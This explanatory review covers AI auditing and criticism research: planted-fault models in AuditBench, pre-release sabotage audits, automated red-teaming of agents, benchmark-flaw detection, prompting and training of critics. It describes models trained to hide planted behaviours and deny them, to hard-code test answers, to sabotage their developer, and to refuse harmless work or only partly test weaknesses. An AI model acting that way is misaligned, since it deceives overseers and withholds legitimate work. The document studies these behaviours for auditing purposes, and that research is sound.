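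### Finding a hidden habit in a language model

A language model accepts any text, so a critic can't search its inputs in this systematic way, and nobody has a full list of the ways the model might misbehave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 language models with known faults and measured how often an automated investigator found the faults.

The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours to plant. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in many answers. Others appear only in certain situations. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations that demonstrate it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also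 trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and training against confession.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and tool. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a run could succeed even if nine of them were wrong.

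| Tools available to the investigator | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and another way of drawing text from the target (three versions) | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of earlier automated audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the target's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

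The second and third rows use the same underlying methods, which helped only when another model came up with many different inputs. The investigator therefore had useful methods in both cases but didn't use them well on its own.

Success also varied widely between targets. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. No tool raised success on the hardest targets by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

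The best tool, which has the target continue a piece of text, succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents containing thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour. Those models could presumably reproduce some of that material. A model that developed a flaw by accident may never have been trained on a description of it, so success on the other models is probably a better guide to natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even those models may be unusually easy cases. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves concentrated traces, while a natural flaw may be more spread out.

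### Why evidence doesn't always help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent works out. The simplest of their three explanations for the gap is that agents don't use their tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had the plain text-continuation tool, it never called the tool.

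Tools can also distract the investigator. The honesty tool often made targets report faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued instead of exploring further. The audit summaries also distracted investigators, who questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone and, in half of these runs, used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Investigators with the summaries were better at finding that a target deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at finding a strong concern for animal welfare (37 of 64 runs, down from 60). Pooling the two set-ups would probably catch more than either does alone, because each partly covers what the other misses.

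Finally, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One target grew more and more peppy as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A tool that reads the target's internal state pointed to programming problems, yet the investigator asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. Recognising a good hypothesis is much easier than thinking of one, which may also be why Ebadian and colleagues' models did better once they knew what category of flaw to look for.

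Tools that read or change a target's internal state had mixed results. Five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets but slightly lowered it on targets with the stronger training against confession. By contrast, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier Anthropic post from 2025, reported that tools for interpreting a model's internal state and for searching its training data were key to finding the hidden objective of a single test model. The two results are compatible, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool's usefulness depends heavily on how the target acquired its fault, so conclusions from one target may not carry over to others.

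Newer work doesn't yet show how a much stronger investigator would do. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar set-up from October, in which an agent tried to recover gender or race bias planted in models for clinical use. To save money, the agent ran on gemma-4-31b, a fairly small open model, which the researchers chose after comparing several candidates with GPT-5 on a few targets. They measured how much a tool's output revealed about the bias separately from how well the agent identified it. For gender bias, models that had kept more of their original chat quality revealed less through one of the tools (a correlation of −0.40). For race bias, models that were more accurate in their clinical domain revealed more (+0.49). So here too, the difficulty depended on how the bias was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues think the tool-to-agent gap may narrow as agents become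 more capable. That seems plausible, but testing it would require running the strongest current models on the same 56 targets.

### Automated audits before release

Developers already use such agents on models they are about to release. *ANCHOR* (2026) notes that Anthropic used its auditing agents to test Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote in a 2025 post that one of these agents, which searches broadly for bad behaviour, supplied findings for the published assessment of Claude 4. Anthropic and OpenAI also evaluated each other's public models in 2025, and Anthropic reported that OpenAI's results had taught it about limitations in its own models.

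Many of these audits use a design like that of Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. One model invents a scenario and plays the user and any software involved, the target responds, and another model scores the transcript. The main weakness of this design, as *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) explains, is that invented scenarios tend to be contrived or inconsistent and can contain clues that the situation is a test. A target that notices the clues may behave differently than it would in real use. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5 (the report on its testing published at release), Anthropic therefore started some audits from selected real coding sessions by its own staff.

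The choice of scenarios matters at least as much. The summaries that helped Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator so little came from Petri with its standard starting instructions. Many of these instructions give the target a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. Testing for sabotage is reasonable, but it is unlikely to reveal that a model makes up citations.

A system card can list the faults an audit found but not the audit's recall (the share of the model's faults it found), because nobody knows all the faults the model has. To get some idea of recall, Anthropic planted faults and ran its usual audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditing agent to audit five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign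 model.

The three successes out of three are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 30%. Unlike the models in AuditBench, the saboteurs also had no training to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. Because a person and an agent worked together, the test doesn't show what either would have found alone.

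### Are automated attackers better than people?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and human attackers on the same set of challenges, in each of which the attacker must make an AI system fail in a particular way. Automated attackers had the higher success rate on most of them. They did best on challenges where systematic exploration or pattern matching helped, while people sometimes did better on those that called for creative reasoning.

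A comparison between human and automated attackers can be unfair even when both face the same challenges. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that people in open competitions range from beginners to experts, so an average over all of them can understate how strong the skilled ones are. Human and automated attempts also take very different amounts of resources. An automated attacker may make orders of magnitude more attempts and still be the better choice if it finishes sooner or finds more breaks. Comparing results per attempt therefore tends to favour people, while comparing them per challenge tends to favour machines.

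People and agents usually receive different red-teaming tasks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares instructions from past exercises. Instructions for people tended to be long and about a specific domain in which the participants had expertise, such as healthcare. People typically worked through a chat window. Instructions for agents were mostly about harm in general, and the agents had programmatic access to a wider range of systems. If people and agents find different flaws, the instructions and access could be the reason.

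*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) comes closer to isolating the source of the ideas, because it tests the same automated framework with different libraries of attacks. The framework's attack success rate was 75% with only human-devised attacks and 78% with only model-proposed ones. With both, the rate was 82% in the paper's table and 86% in its text. Models therefore seem about as good as people at supplying ideas for this framework to use. But the model that proposed attacks had presumably learned from published human ones, so the two sources aren't independent. The experiment also doesn't test whether a person would use those ideas better than the framework did.

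Comparisons between automated methods can control many more conditions. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested attack methods against coding agents, using the same tasks, judges, and limits on time and text per attack for every method. Each method first searched for weaknesses on one set of tasks, then had a single attempt at each task in a separate set, with no feedback. Their method succeeded on 47.0% of these held-out tasks, averaged over 18 settings, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival methods.

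Mao and colleagues also replayed the attacks that the makers of the test scenarios had already published. Averaging the results in their table gives about 37% for the published attacks, higher than for any of the five rival methods. In one of the three scenarios, the published attacks did slightly better than the researchers' own method. The comparison isn't quite fair to the automated methods, which had to adapt earlier findings to tasks they hadn't seen. It still suggests that beating other automated attackers is a weak test, and that studies should also compare new methods with known attacks.

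The new method stores an explanation of why an attack worked, the condition it depended on and the evidence that would refute the explanation, whereas its rivals store the successful attack itself. A separate agent criticises these explanations after every ten attempts. Removing that critic hardly changed the success rate during the search (from 74.00% to 72.46%), but it lowered success on held-out tasks by 17.78 points. An attacker can evidently do well on familiar tasks without understanding the weakness it exploits. The explanations also helped with repair, as fixing the conditions identified in them cut the attack success rate in one scenario by 41.11 points, 14.44 points more than the strongest general-purpose defence.

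None of these studies settles whether people or machines are better attackers, and each may be better at different tasks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says manual red teaming is still critical for discovering new kinds of attack, even though partly or fully automated methods are increasingly common.

### Did the harmful action actually happen?

Attack success rates mean little if the judge is wrong about which attacks succeeded. Red-teaming services, sold by companies or shared by developers, generate attacks on an AI agent, send them and grade the outcome. A service may see only the agent's replies, so it can count a confidential file as sent when the agent only claimed to have sent it, or miss damage that the agent caused elsewhere and didn't mention.

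*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests the services themselves, using 46 scenarios in ten existing open-source applications, including an online shop, a banking assistant and a smart home controller. Each scenario specifies a security rule, a particular violation for the service to bring about, and what the attacker may access. A separate program checks the application's records for that violation. In one shop scenario, the agent must not email a customer's details to a seller, so the program searches the outgoing mail for real customer data. The program does not use the service's own verdict, which the researchers record separately to study disagreements.

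In the banking scenario where the attacker plants something in advance, the researchers record the account's state only after the planting, because otherwise the checker could count the attacker's preparations as the agent's actions. They also log timeouts and failed deliveries separately, because an attack that never arrived doesn't test whether the agent would have resisted it.

Zhou and colleagues have so far published only two case studies, both using a service called Promptfoo as the attacker. In one, a coding agent received ten messages and never revealed the protected credentials. In the other, an office assistant at first refused to share figures from a confidential memo but disclosed all three protected items by the fifth message. The checker confirmed the disclosure from internal messages between agents and from the reply that the attacker saw. Two runs are too few to estimate a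 success rate, and the coding agent may still be vulnerable to a longer or different attack.

The case studies also don't measure how often a service's verdict is wrong. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) is more informative on this, although its numbers are small. One automated attacker reported 26 findings in three minutes, but only five were real attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler attackers with a minute each reported seven findings between them, three of them real, and covered two types. The first attacker therefore reported almost four times as many findings but found only two more real attacks.

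### Finding faults in benchmarks

The tests that researchers apply to AI models also have flaws, and models are fairly good at finding them. A modern benchmark task for agents includes an instruction, a reference solution, a program that grades the answer, and the computer environment where the agent works. These parts have to agree, and an error in any of them can make a correct answer count as wrong.

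*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model all four parts of a task and prompts it to look for inconsistencies. In one task, the instruction named one data file but the reference solution read a different one. In another, the instruction required a list of drugs in a chemical notation but the grading program checked for their ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instruction exactly would have failed.

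Both errors came from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had already gone through several rounds of expert review. BenchGuard found 12 defects there, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all of them. This is good evidence that the defects are real, but the list includes only defects that BenchGuard found, so it can't show how many BenchGuard missed.

To estimate recall, Tu and colleagues used 50 bioinformatics tasks from another benchmark, BIXBench. Experts working independently of BenchGuard had revised 17 of these tasks, and the researchers split the revisions into 24 issues. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models, exactly matching 13 issues (54%). Together, the five models exactly matched 20 (83%), or 23 if partial matches count. The audit cost less than $15. Pooling helped even more here than in Litvak's test on psychology papers, though with only 24 issues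 the size of the gain is uncertain.

The five models produced 383 findings for these 50 tasks, including duplicates, and 272 of them didn't match an expert revision. Some of these unmatched findings were real problems that the experts had missed. In one task, all five models noticed that the reference solution dropped two samples, which the instruction didn't mention. Tu and colleagues reviewed the unmatched findings and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies, which formed five distinct clusters after duplicates were removed. They classified the rest as matters such as scoring warnings, debatable scientific choices and minor clarifications.

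Many of the findings concerned instructions that left something out. In Litvak's study, by contrast, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Omissions were probably easier to find here because the reference solution shows what the instruction should have mentioned, while Litvak's critics had only the paper.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It looked for misleading or incomplete instructions, environments that lacked what a task needed, and grading that rejected good answers or accepted bad ones. It flagged 25.7% of the tasks for at least one major issue, meaning one that should make the task unsolvable. The rate ranged from 13.2% for mathematics to 42.2% for safety and alignment.

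These are the model's judgements, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand, 56 major issues from 12 prominent benchmarks. They confirmed 73% under a strict standard and 91% at least in part. With a sample this size, the true strict rate could reasonably be anywhere from 60% to 83%. If the 73% rate applied across all the benchmarks, roughly 19% of tasks would have a major flaw instead of 25.7%. But the sample may not represent the medical and safety benchmarks where the agent flagged the most issues, and grading is harder to judge there than in mathematics. So the ranking of fields is less certain than the conclusion that serious flaws are common.

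Better evidence comes from comparing the audit with fixes proposed by people who hadn't seen it. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, had proposed fixes that Wang and colleagues divided into 21 issues, excluding some routine ones. The audit found 14 of these issues under the strict standard, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers hadn't changed. The researchers checked 11 findings from seven of those tasks and fully confirmed 8, so the maintainers had missed some real defects.

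For this comparison, the agent could also read logs of earlier attempts at each task. Across the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both with and without logs, the agent missed or rated as less serious about half of the issues without logs that it rated as major with them. Some problems, such as a missing program, may become obvious only when someone tries to do the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, reviewers strictly confirmed 92% of 25 major issues found with logs, a higher share than in the sample found without them.

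When both used Claude Opus 4.6, the agent also matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues, compared with 13 for BenchGuard. On ScienceAgentBench, both matched 10 of 12. A difference this small could be due to chance, and neither result suggests that a more elaborate agent does much better than a single careful comparison of a task's parts.

Flawed tasks can distort benchmark scores. Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. Scores should rise if the removed tasks reject correct answers, but they would also rise if those tasks were merely hard. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents' failures explained the additional issues found with logs and concluded that they did not. The high confirmation rate on SWE-bench Verified also suggests that most of its flagged tasks are faulty.

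## Which instructions and working procedures make a model criticise harder?

Changing the question or the procedure around it can make a model criticise more harshly without retraining. Most of these changes make the model report more problems, so a change is useful only if recall rises by more than false alarms do, but some of the best-known experiments measure only recall.

### Three ways to ask about one plan

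In a hypothetical example, a company plans to test whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Staff will write 200 such requests, adjust the chatbot's instructions until it refuses at least 95% of them, and then publish the refusal rate on the same 200. The flaw is that the company tunes and tests on the same requests, so the published rate will probably be too high.

| What someone asks the critic | What the critic has to do |
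|---|---|
| General request: review this plan | Decide what counts as a problem and which problems matter |
| Targeted question: can the test requests influence the chatbot before the final test? | Follow the 200 requests through the plan and answer yes or no |
| Demand for a demonstration: describe a chatbot that would pass this test and still be unsafe | Build a case that a reader can check, or admit that it can't |

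A critic could answer the general request with accurate comments about sample size and never mention the flaw. The targeted question almost reveals the flaw, but whoever writes it must already suspect something similar. The demonstration takes more work. One answer is a chatbot given a list of the 200 requests and instructed to refuse only those. It would score 100%, and a reader can see why without trusting the critic's judgement.

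### Targeted questions and checklists

A targeted question helps because the critic no longer has to decide what to look for. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Liu and Shah found in pilot studies of paper reviewing that prompts aimed at errors can work better than requests for a whole review, according to Yang's *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026).

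*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports a larger test, in which two open models reviewed 55 machine-learning papers containing 145 planted errors. With an ordinary prompt, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. A one-sentence instruction to check the numbers in the abstract against the results, and the text against the figures, raised this to 22.2%. Many of the planted errors were contradictions like these, so the instruction partly told the models what kind of flaw to expect, which also helped in *Tampered ML*. Alharbi used the instruction only on papers with planted errors, so the experiment can't show how many false alarms it would cause on sound ones.

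Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, did measure false alarms. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed short programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written. The defective programs had passed the tests that the reviewer could see but failed a hidden set. Adding one sentence to the reviewer's rules, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover, raised recall by 30.9 percentage points but also raised flags on correct programs by 20.7 points. When Haiku revised the programs once in response to the reviews, the added sentence raised the share that passed the hidden tests by 5.4 points, which could be chance.

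An AI agent designed and ran these studies under Dong's direction, and no person rated any of the results. But hidden tests determined which programs were defective, so the main figures don't depend on a model's judgment.

Better questions can't recover every miss. Three kinds of reviewer, with 20 readings between them, never flagged 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two models later judged that in 44 of these, the written specification didn't settle what the program should do in the case it failed, which would leave a critic little basis for objecting.

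An instruction can also reduce false alarms by making clear what the critic is reviewing. In another of Dong's experiments, the reviewer saw code for one step of a scientific problem. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the reviewer flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because one step did not solve everything. When the description named the single step as the deliverable, this fell to 36.0%. Recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%, but some of the lost catches probably hadn't identified the actual defect, since complaining that a defective step didn't solve the whole problem would have counted as a catch.

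A checklist of targeted questions can miss problems it doesn't ask about. The grading scheme in *Catching One in Five* had the same weakness, with no heading for half of the confirmed patterns. A sensible compromise is to run the checklist and then ask an open question separately.

More elaborate prompting may add less than people expect. *ProReviewer* (2026) compares three prompt-based systems for reviewing papers, all running on Qwen3.5. On 115 papers with one planted error each, the systems caught 15%, 19% and 21% of the errors. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a simple reviewer caught 6.4% of the contradictions in a set of papers. Switching it to Claude Sonnet 4 and no longer cutting the papers short raised this to 16.4%. The researchers' own multi-step procedure added about 12 points more, roughly as much as those two changes combined.

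### Asking for a set number of flaws

People often ask a critic for ten flaws, say, so that it won't stop after two. Yang tested something close to this by telling models how many errors a text contained. The texts were 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English, in which an annotator had marked between three and seven errors. Six models saw each passage with five different prompts:

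- The prompt asked whether the passage had any grammatical errors.
- The prompt said that it had errors, without a number.
- The prompt gave the true number.
- The prompt gave a number that was two too high.
- The prompt gave a number that was two too low.

The high and low error counts claimed in the prompts differed by four. For the four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the number of errors reported changed by 3.3 to 3.7 on average, so these models nearly always reported about as many errors as the prompt had claimed. For Google's two Gemini models, the number changed by only 0.1 to 0.2. They also reported too few errors with every prompt, so the small change doesn't mean they were more careful.

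For example, GPT-4o found one of the four errors in one passage when asked the open question. When told there were six, it repeated that one and invented five more, four of them about nonexistent spaces before punctuation. It missed the other three real errors both times. When given a low number for another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its list from 11 items to two.

This matters for measurement as well as for prompting. Some evaluations score a critic by whether it reports the right number of errors. If a text has *n* errors and the model reports *m*, the score Yang examined works out as

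Count-F1 = 2 × min(*m*, *n*) / (*m* + *n*)

If a score compares only the number of errors reported with the number present, a model that reports four imaginary errors in a text with four real ones scores 100%. In a follow-up on 83 passages, telling models the true number of errors raised this score by 22 percentage points on average. A score based on the actual corrections rose by only 4 points, so most of the gain came from matching the number rather than finding more errors.

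All six models scored best at locating errors when the prompt understated how many there were. That score weights precision more heavily than recall, and the matching was rough, but the result suggests that a model asked for fewer objections tends to keep its better ones. Someone with little time to read criticism might reasonably ask for the three strongest flaws, accepting that the critic will leave out some real ones.

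Merely telling models that errors existed significantly changed the count for only two of them, by about 0.6 errors each. Telling models about a flaw helped more in *Tampered ML*, perhaps because those models had to choose between two designs and couldn't pad a list.

Yang's prompts stated the number as a fact, whereas a request for ten flaws is an order. An order presumably pushes a model at least as hard, since listing only four would disobey it. Grammar is also an easier subject than research design, and the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for research design. It would be safer to ask for every flaw the critic can support and to say that an empty list is acceptable.

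### Giving the critic an opponent's role

Another common instruction is to act as a hostile reviewer or an attacker. This might help because the model's task is then to object, and it would fail at that task by staying agreeable. But the instruction may only make the model more willing to object, as the threat-hunting prompt did in Shahriar and colleagues' code reviews.

Arguing both sides is meant to correct for this. One model attacks, another defends, and a judge decides which objections to uphold. *RADAR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar system to judge whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request is unsafe. One model checks the reply against explicit rules, and another looks for hidden risks. A third model challenges both verdicts, the first two revise them, and after several rounds a fourth model decides.

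On 800 difficult cases, the full system was right 97.4% of the time. The same four models reached 92.6% when they debated without assigned roles and then voted, and 91.8% when they voted without debating. Debate alone therefore added less than a percentage point, or about six cases. The full system added nearly five more points, but it both assigned roles and replaced the vote with a final judge, so the roles may not account for the whole gain.

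The task was also closer to grading than to criticism, because the models judged one short reply and did not have to search for a flaw. Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped slightly when they used three copies of each of the first two roles. They attribute the drop to models with the same perspective reinforcing shared mistakes.

### When the model declines to attack

Safety training teaches models to refuse requests that look harmful. A request to break into a program, or to get a dangerous answer from another model, can look harmful even when the person asking owns the system. This is why Zhang and colleagues left Claude and GPT models out of their decoy experiment. Models can also refuse harmless work, as when Claude Fable 5 declined some of the comparisons in *Tampered ML*.

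A model can also refuse partially, which is harder to notice. It might describe a weakness in general terms but not test it, or try only mild attacks and report that the system withstood them. A reader could easily take the result as evidence that the system is safe.

Testers should therefore count refusals separately from misses. Suppose a critic declines 20 of 100 tasks and finds the flaw in 60 of the other 80. Its recall is 60% if refusals count as misses and 75% on the tasks it attempted. A user would get the 60% rate, but 75% is closer to what the model can do, though the declined tasks may have been harder than the rest.

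Developers sometimes avoid the problem by testing with helpful-only versions of their models. This gives a better idea of a model's ability, and of what someone who got past the safeguards could do with it. It doesn't show how well the released model would perform as a critic, and people outside the company usually can't use these versions.

### Generating many candidates and filtering them

A critic can also list many possible flaws first, then discard the weak ones in a separate step. When a single prompt combines the two, the model may hold back a doubtful but important objection because it is trying to be right every time.

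Running the same critic repeatedly is the simplest way to get more candidates. In Dong's main study, one reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Recall rose by about 1.7 points for each extra point of false alarms, slightly more than with the added sentence about the visible tests.

Only about a tenth of the programs were defective, so with eight readings only about one flag in six would be on a defective program. Among 1,000 programs, eight readings would catch about 30 of the 100 defective ones but also flag about 144 of the 900 correct ones. A filter is needed, and the obvious one is to keep only the findings that the critic rates as serious.

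Counting only the comments that a model rated serious enough to block the program worked badly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over eight readings, it commented on 59.1% of the defective programs and 34.0% of the correct ones. When Dong counted only blocking comments, these figures fell to 3.6% and 3.3%. The filter removed most of the false alarms but left almost no difference between defective and correct programs. It hardly changed GPT-5.6 Terra's results. Dong did not plan this comparison in advance, and a comment on a defective program may not identify the actual defect.

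Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, also found that severity ratings are a weak guide to whether a report is correct. Models reviewing another model's work rated 70.0% of their correct reports as major or critical, but also 54.7% of the reports that matched no planted error. If 30 of 100 reports are correct, keeping only those rated major or critical leaves about 21 correct reports and 38 others. This raises precision from 30% to about 35% but discards nearly a third of the correct reports. Some of the unmatched reports may describe genuine flaws that nobody planted, so the filter could be somewhat better than this.

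These experiments tested only filters based on the critic's own rating. A separate model that checks each candidate criticism against the original work might do better. Anthropic uses a second copy of the model this way for software flaws, but in that case the critic has already run the program.

### A critic that did not write the work

A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation may defend it instead of examining it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models the same errors, presented either as their own text or as someone else's. On average, the models failed to fix 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could otherwise correct. Adding the single word "Wait" cut this failure rate by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), so the models were evidently able to correct many of these errors.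 The tests used open models without extended reasoning, so newer models may behave differently.

Extended reasoning may not fully solve the problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated the same essays as less harmful when presented as their own, and the effect was larger when the essay appeared earlier in the same conversation. In a related test on code, the bias persisted in reasoning models and mainly inflated the ratings of incorrect solutions.

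A simple remedy is to open a new conversation and paste in only the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Korean programs, tutorials and talks containing 150 planted errors.

| Where the model reviewed its work | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, once | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same conversation, a second time | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New conversation, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
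| New conversation, with the work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |

Reviewing in a new conversation clearly beat only a repeat review in the same conversation. Its advantage over a single review in the same conversation could be due to chance. Song claimed more in the first version of the paper, but later found that the records of one run might not be genuine model output and excluded it. The reviews in new conversations were also in English and the others in Korean, while an automatic program compared them all with a Korean answer key. A new conversation is still a sensible default for a second look because it takes little extra effort.

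### Several models that check one another

If models miss different flaws, a second review by another developer's model should find more than a second review by the same model. Using the same 30 documents, Song found that one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. Two reviews by the same model also overlapped more than reviews by different models did.

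But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer here. Two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 52.4% of the errors on the 29 documents where both worked, and the mixed pair caught 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better by itself than Claude did reviewing its own work. Results also varied a lot between runs. Claude caught 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors in its three runs, and the 56.7% comes from the best of them.

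Using a different model as the reviewer also introduces false alarms. In at least 136 cases, a reviewer claimed that a feature or tool associated with the model that wrote the work did not exist, probably because the reviewer's training data didn't cover it. These were a small part of the 1,995 unmatched reports, and Song sorted them only by keyword.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms by the damage they caused. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and submitted a final version.

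| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 that worked and fixed three that didn't, so a critic from another company can make good work worse. Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts, but Claude working alone passed slightly more problems at about half the cost. The reviewer was also free to rewrite the whole program, so the gain from Claude's review may come more from solving the problem again than from finding faults in the draft.

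It also matters whether critics see each other's findings. Song describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers who could read previous reviewers' conclusions merely confirmed them. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) withdraws its earlier result on showing one model another's list of findings, because the result did not hold up after a correction for related test items. It still reports that two model families each found flaws the other missed, but this comes from one uncontrolled run. Having critics work separately and combining their lists afterwards at least prevents them from copying each other's mistakes.

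### Requiring a demonstration

Demanding proof should discourage invented flaws outside software too. A critic of a mathematical proof can offer a counterexample, and a critic of a report can offer a quotation or a calculation. Such a rule would have exposed a failure in Alharbi's study, where half of the reviews written without access to a paper's figures described them anyway.

To test how much simple checks can prove, Dong required scientific reports to give the file and line each number came from, and had a program compare the number with its source. The program flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with their sources, but none of the 25 in which someone had written the same wrong result everywhere, including in the source. The model reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason. It usually worked out the answer from the code, and in one case showed that a reported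 1,000 should have been 1.

The same reviewer flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be clean. Eight of these objections were correct, because Dong had introduced mistakes while preparing the reports. The other four relied on faulty calculations or a syntax error that didn't exist. A written calculation helps a reader check an objection but doesn't guarantee that the objection is correct. Running the code would have exposed the faulty calculations.

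The rule lowers recall because some real flaws are hard to demonstrate. A critic can't run anything to prove that a study needed a control group, so under a strict rule it might not mention the problem. One remedy is to let the critic list such doubts separately, labelled as unproven.

### Which methods have controlled evidence

The evidence is strongest for giving targeted instructions and for asking for a stated number of criticisms, because those experiments changed little except the wording. There are also controlled comparisons for starting a fresh conversation and for using a second model, but differences in language and ability, or chance, could explain much of the results. For assigning the model a role, there is one good comparison, on a task that was mostly grading.

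The other methods are supported mainly by their use in practice. They include giving a single critic an opponent's role, arguing both sides of a research paper, and two-stage prompts such as the one used by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Demonstrations have worked well in software, but none of these experiments ran the same critic with and without a demand for proof. Verma came closest by telling models to check the cited page for the quoted words, which raised both recall and false alarms.

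## Can a model be trained to be a better critic?

Researchers have trained models to be better critics in two main ways, by rewarding accurate criticism and by rewarding successful attacks. Both work, at least on flaws similar to those in the training data. But a critic may learn to invent flaws if the reward depends only on its overall verdict, and an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one kind of attack. Much recent work tries to fix these two problems.

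### Learning from people's criticisms

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticize summaries by imitating criticisms that people had written. The model had written the summaries itself, each in answer to a question about one aspect of a story or article. One summary, for example, said that a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and a person criticized it for not mentioning that the setting was a video game.

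The critic helped people find flaws. People who saw its suggestions wrote about 50% more criticisms than people who didn't. Some of the extra criticisms might have been bad suggestions that people accepted, so the researchers also used summaries deliberately written with a hard-to-spot flaw. People found that flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. The share of their criticisms that was valid hardly changed (71% and 73%).

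The researchers also measured the gap between recognising a flaw and stating it. They chose the better of two summaries either from the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each had a flaw, or from how serious people judged the model's written criticisms to be. If the model could state every flaw it recognised, both methods should work about equally well. The yes-or-no judgements did better, and the gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

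Unstated flaws may not explain all of this gap, since a model could judge a summary to be poor from a general impression without identifying a specific flaw. McAleese and colleagues later found something like the reverse in code, where critics caught bugs that classifiers trained to detect them had missed. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. So a yes-or-no judgement can also miss flaws that a model can identify.

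### CriticGPT

A critic that imitates people will struggle to do better than they do. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, on people's ratings of criticism:

1. A programmer inserts a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The programmer compares four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the programmer's own bug descriptions.
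3. The researchers train a reward model to predict which critiques programmers rank highest.
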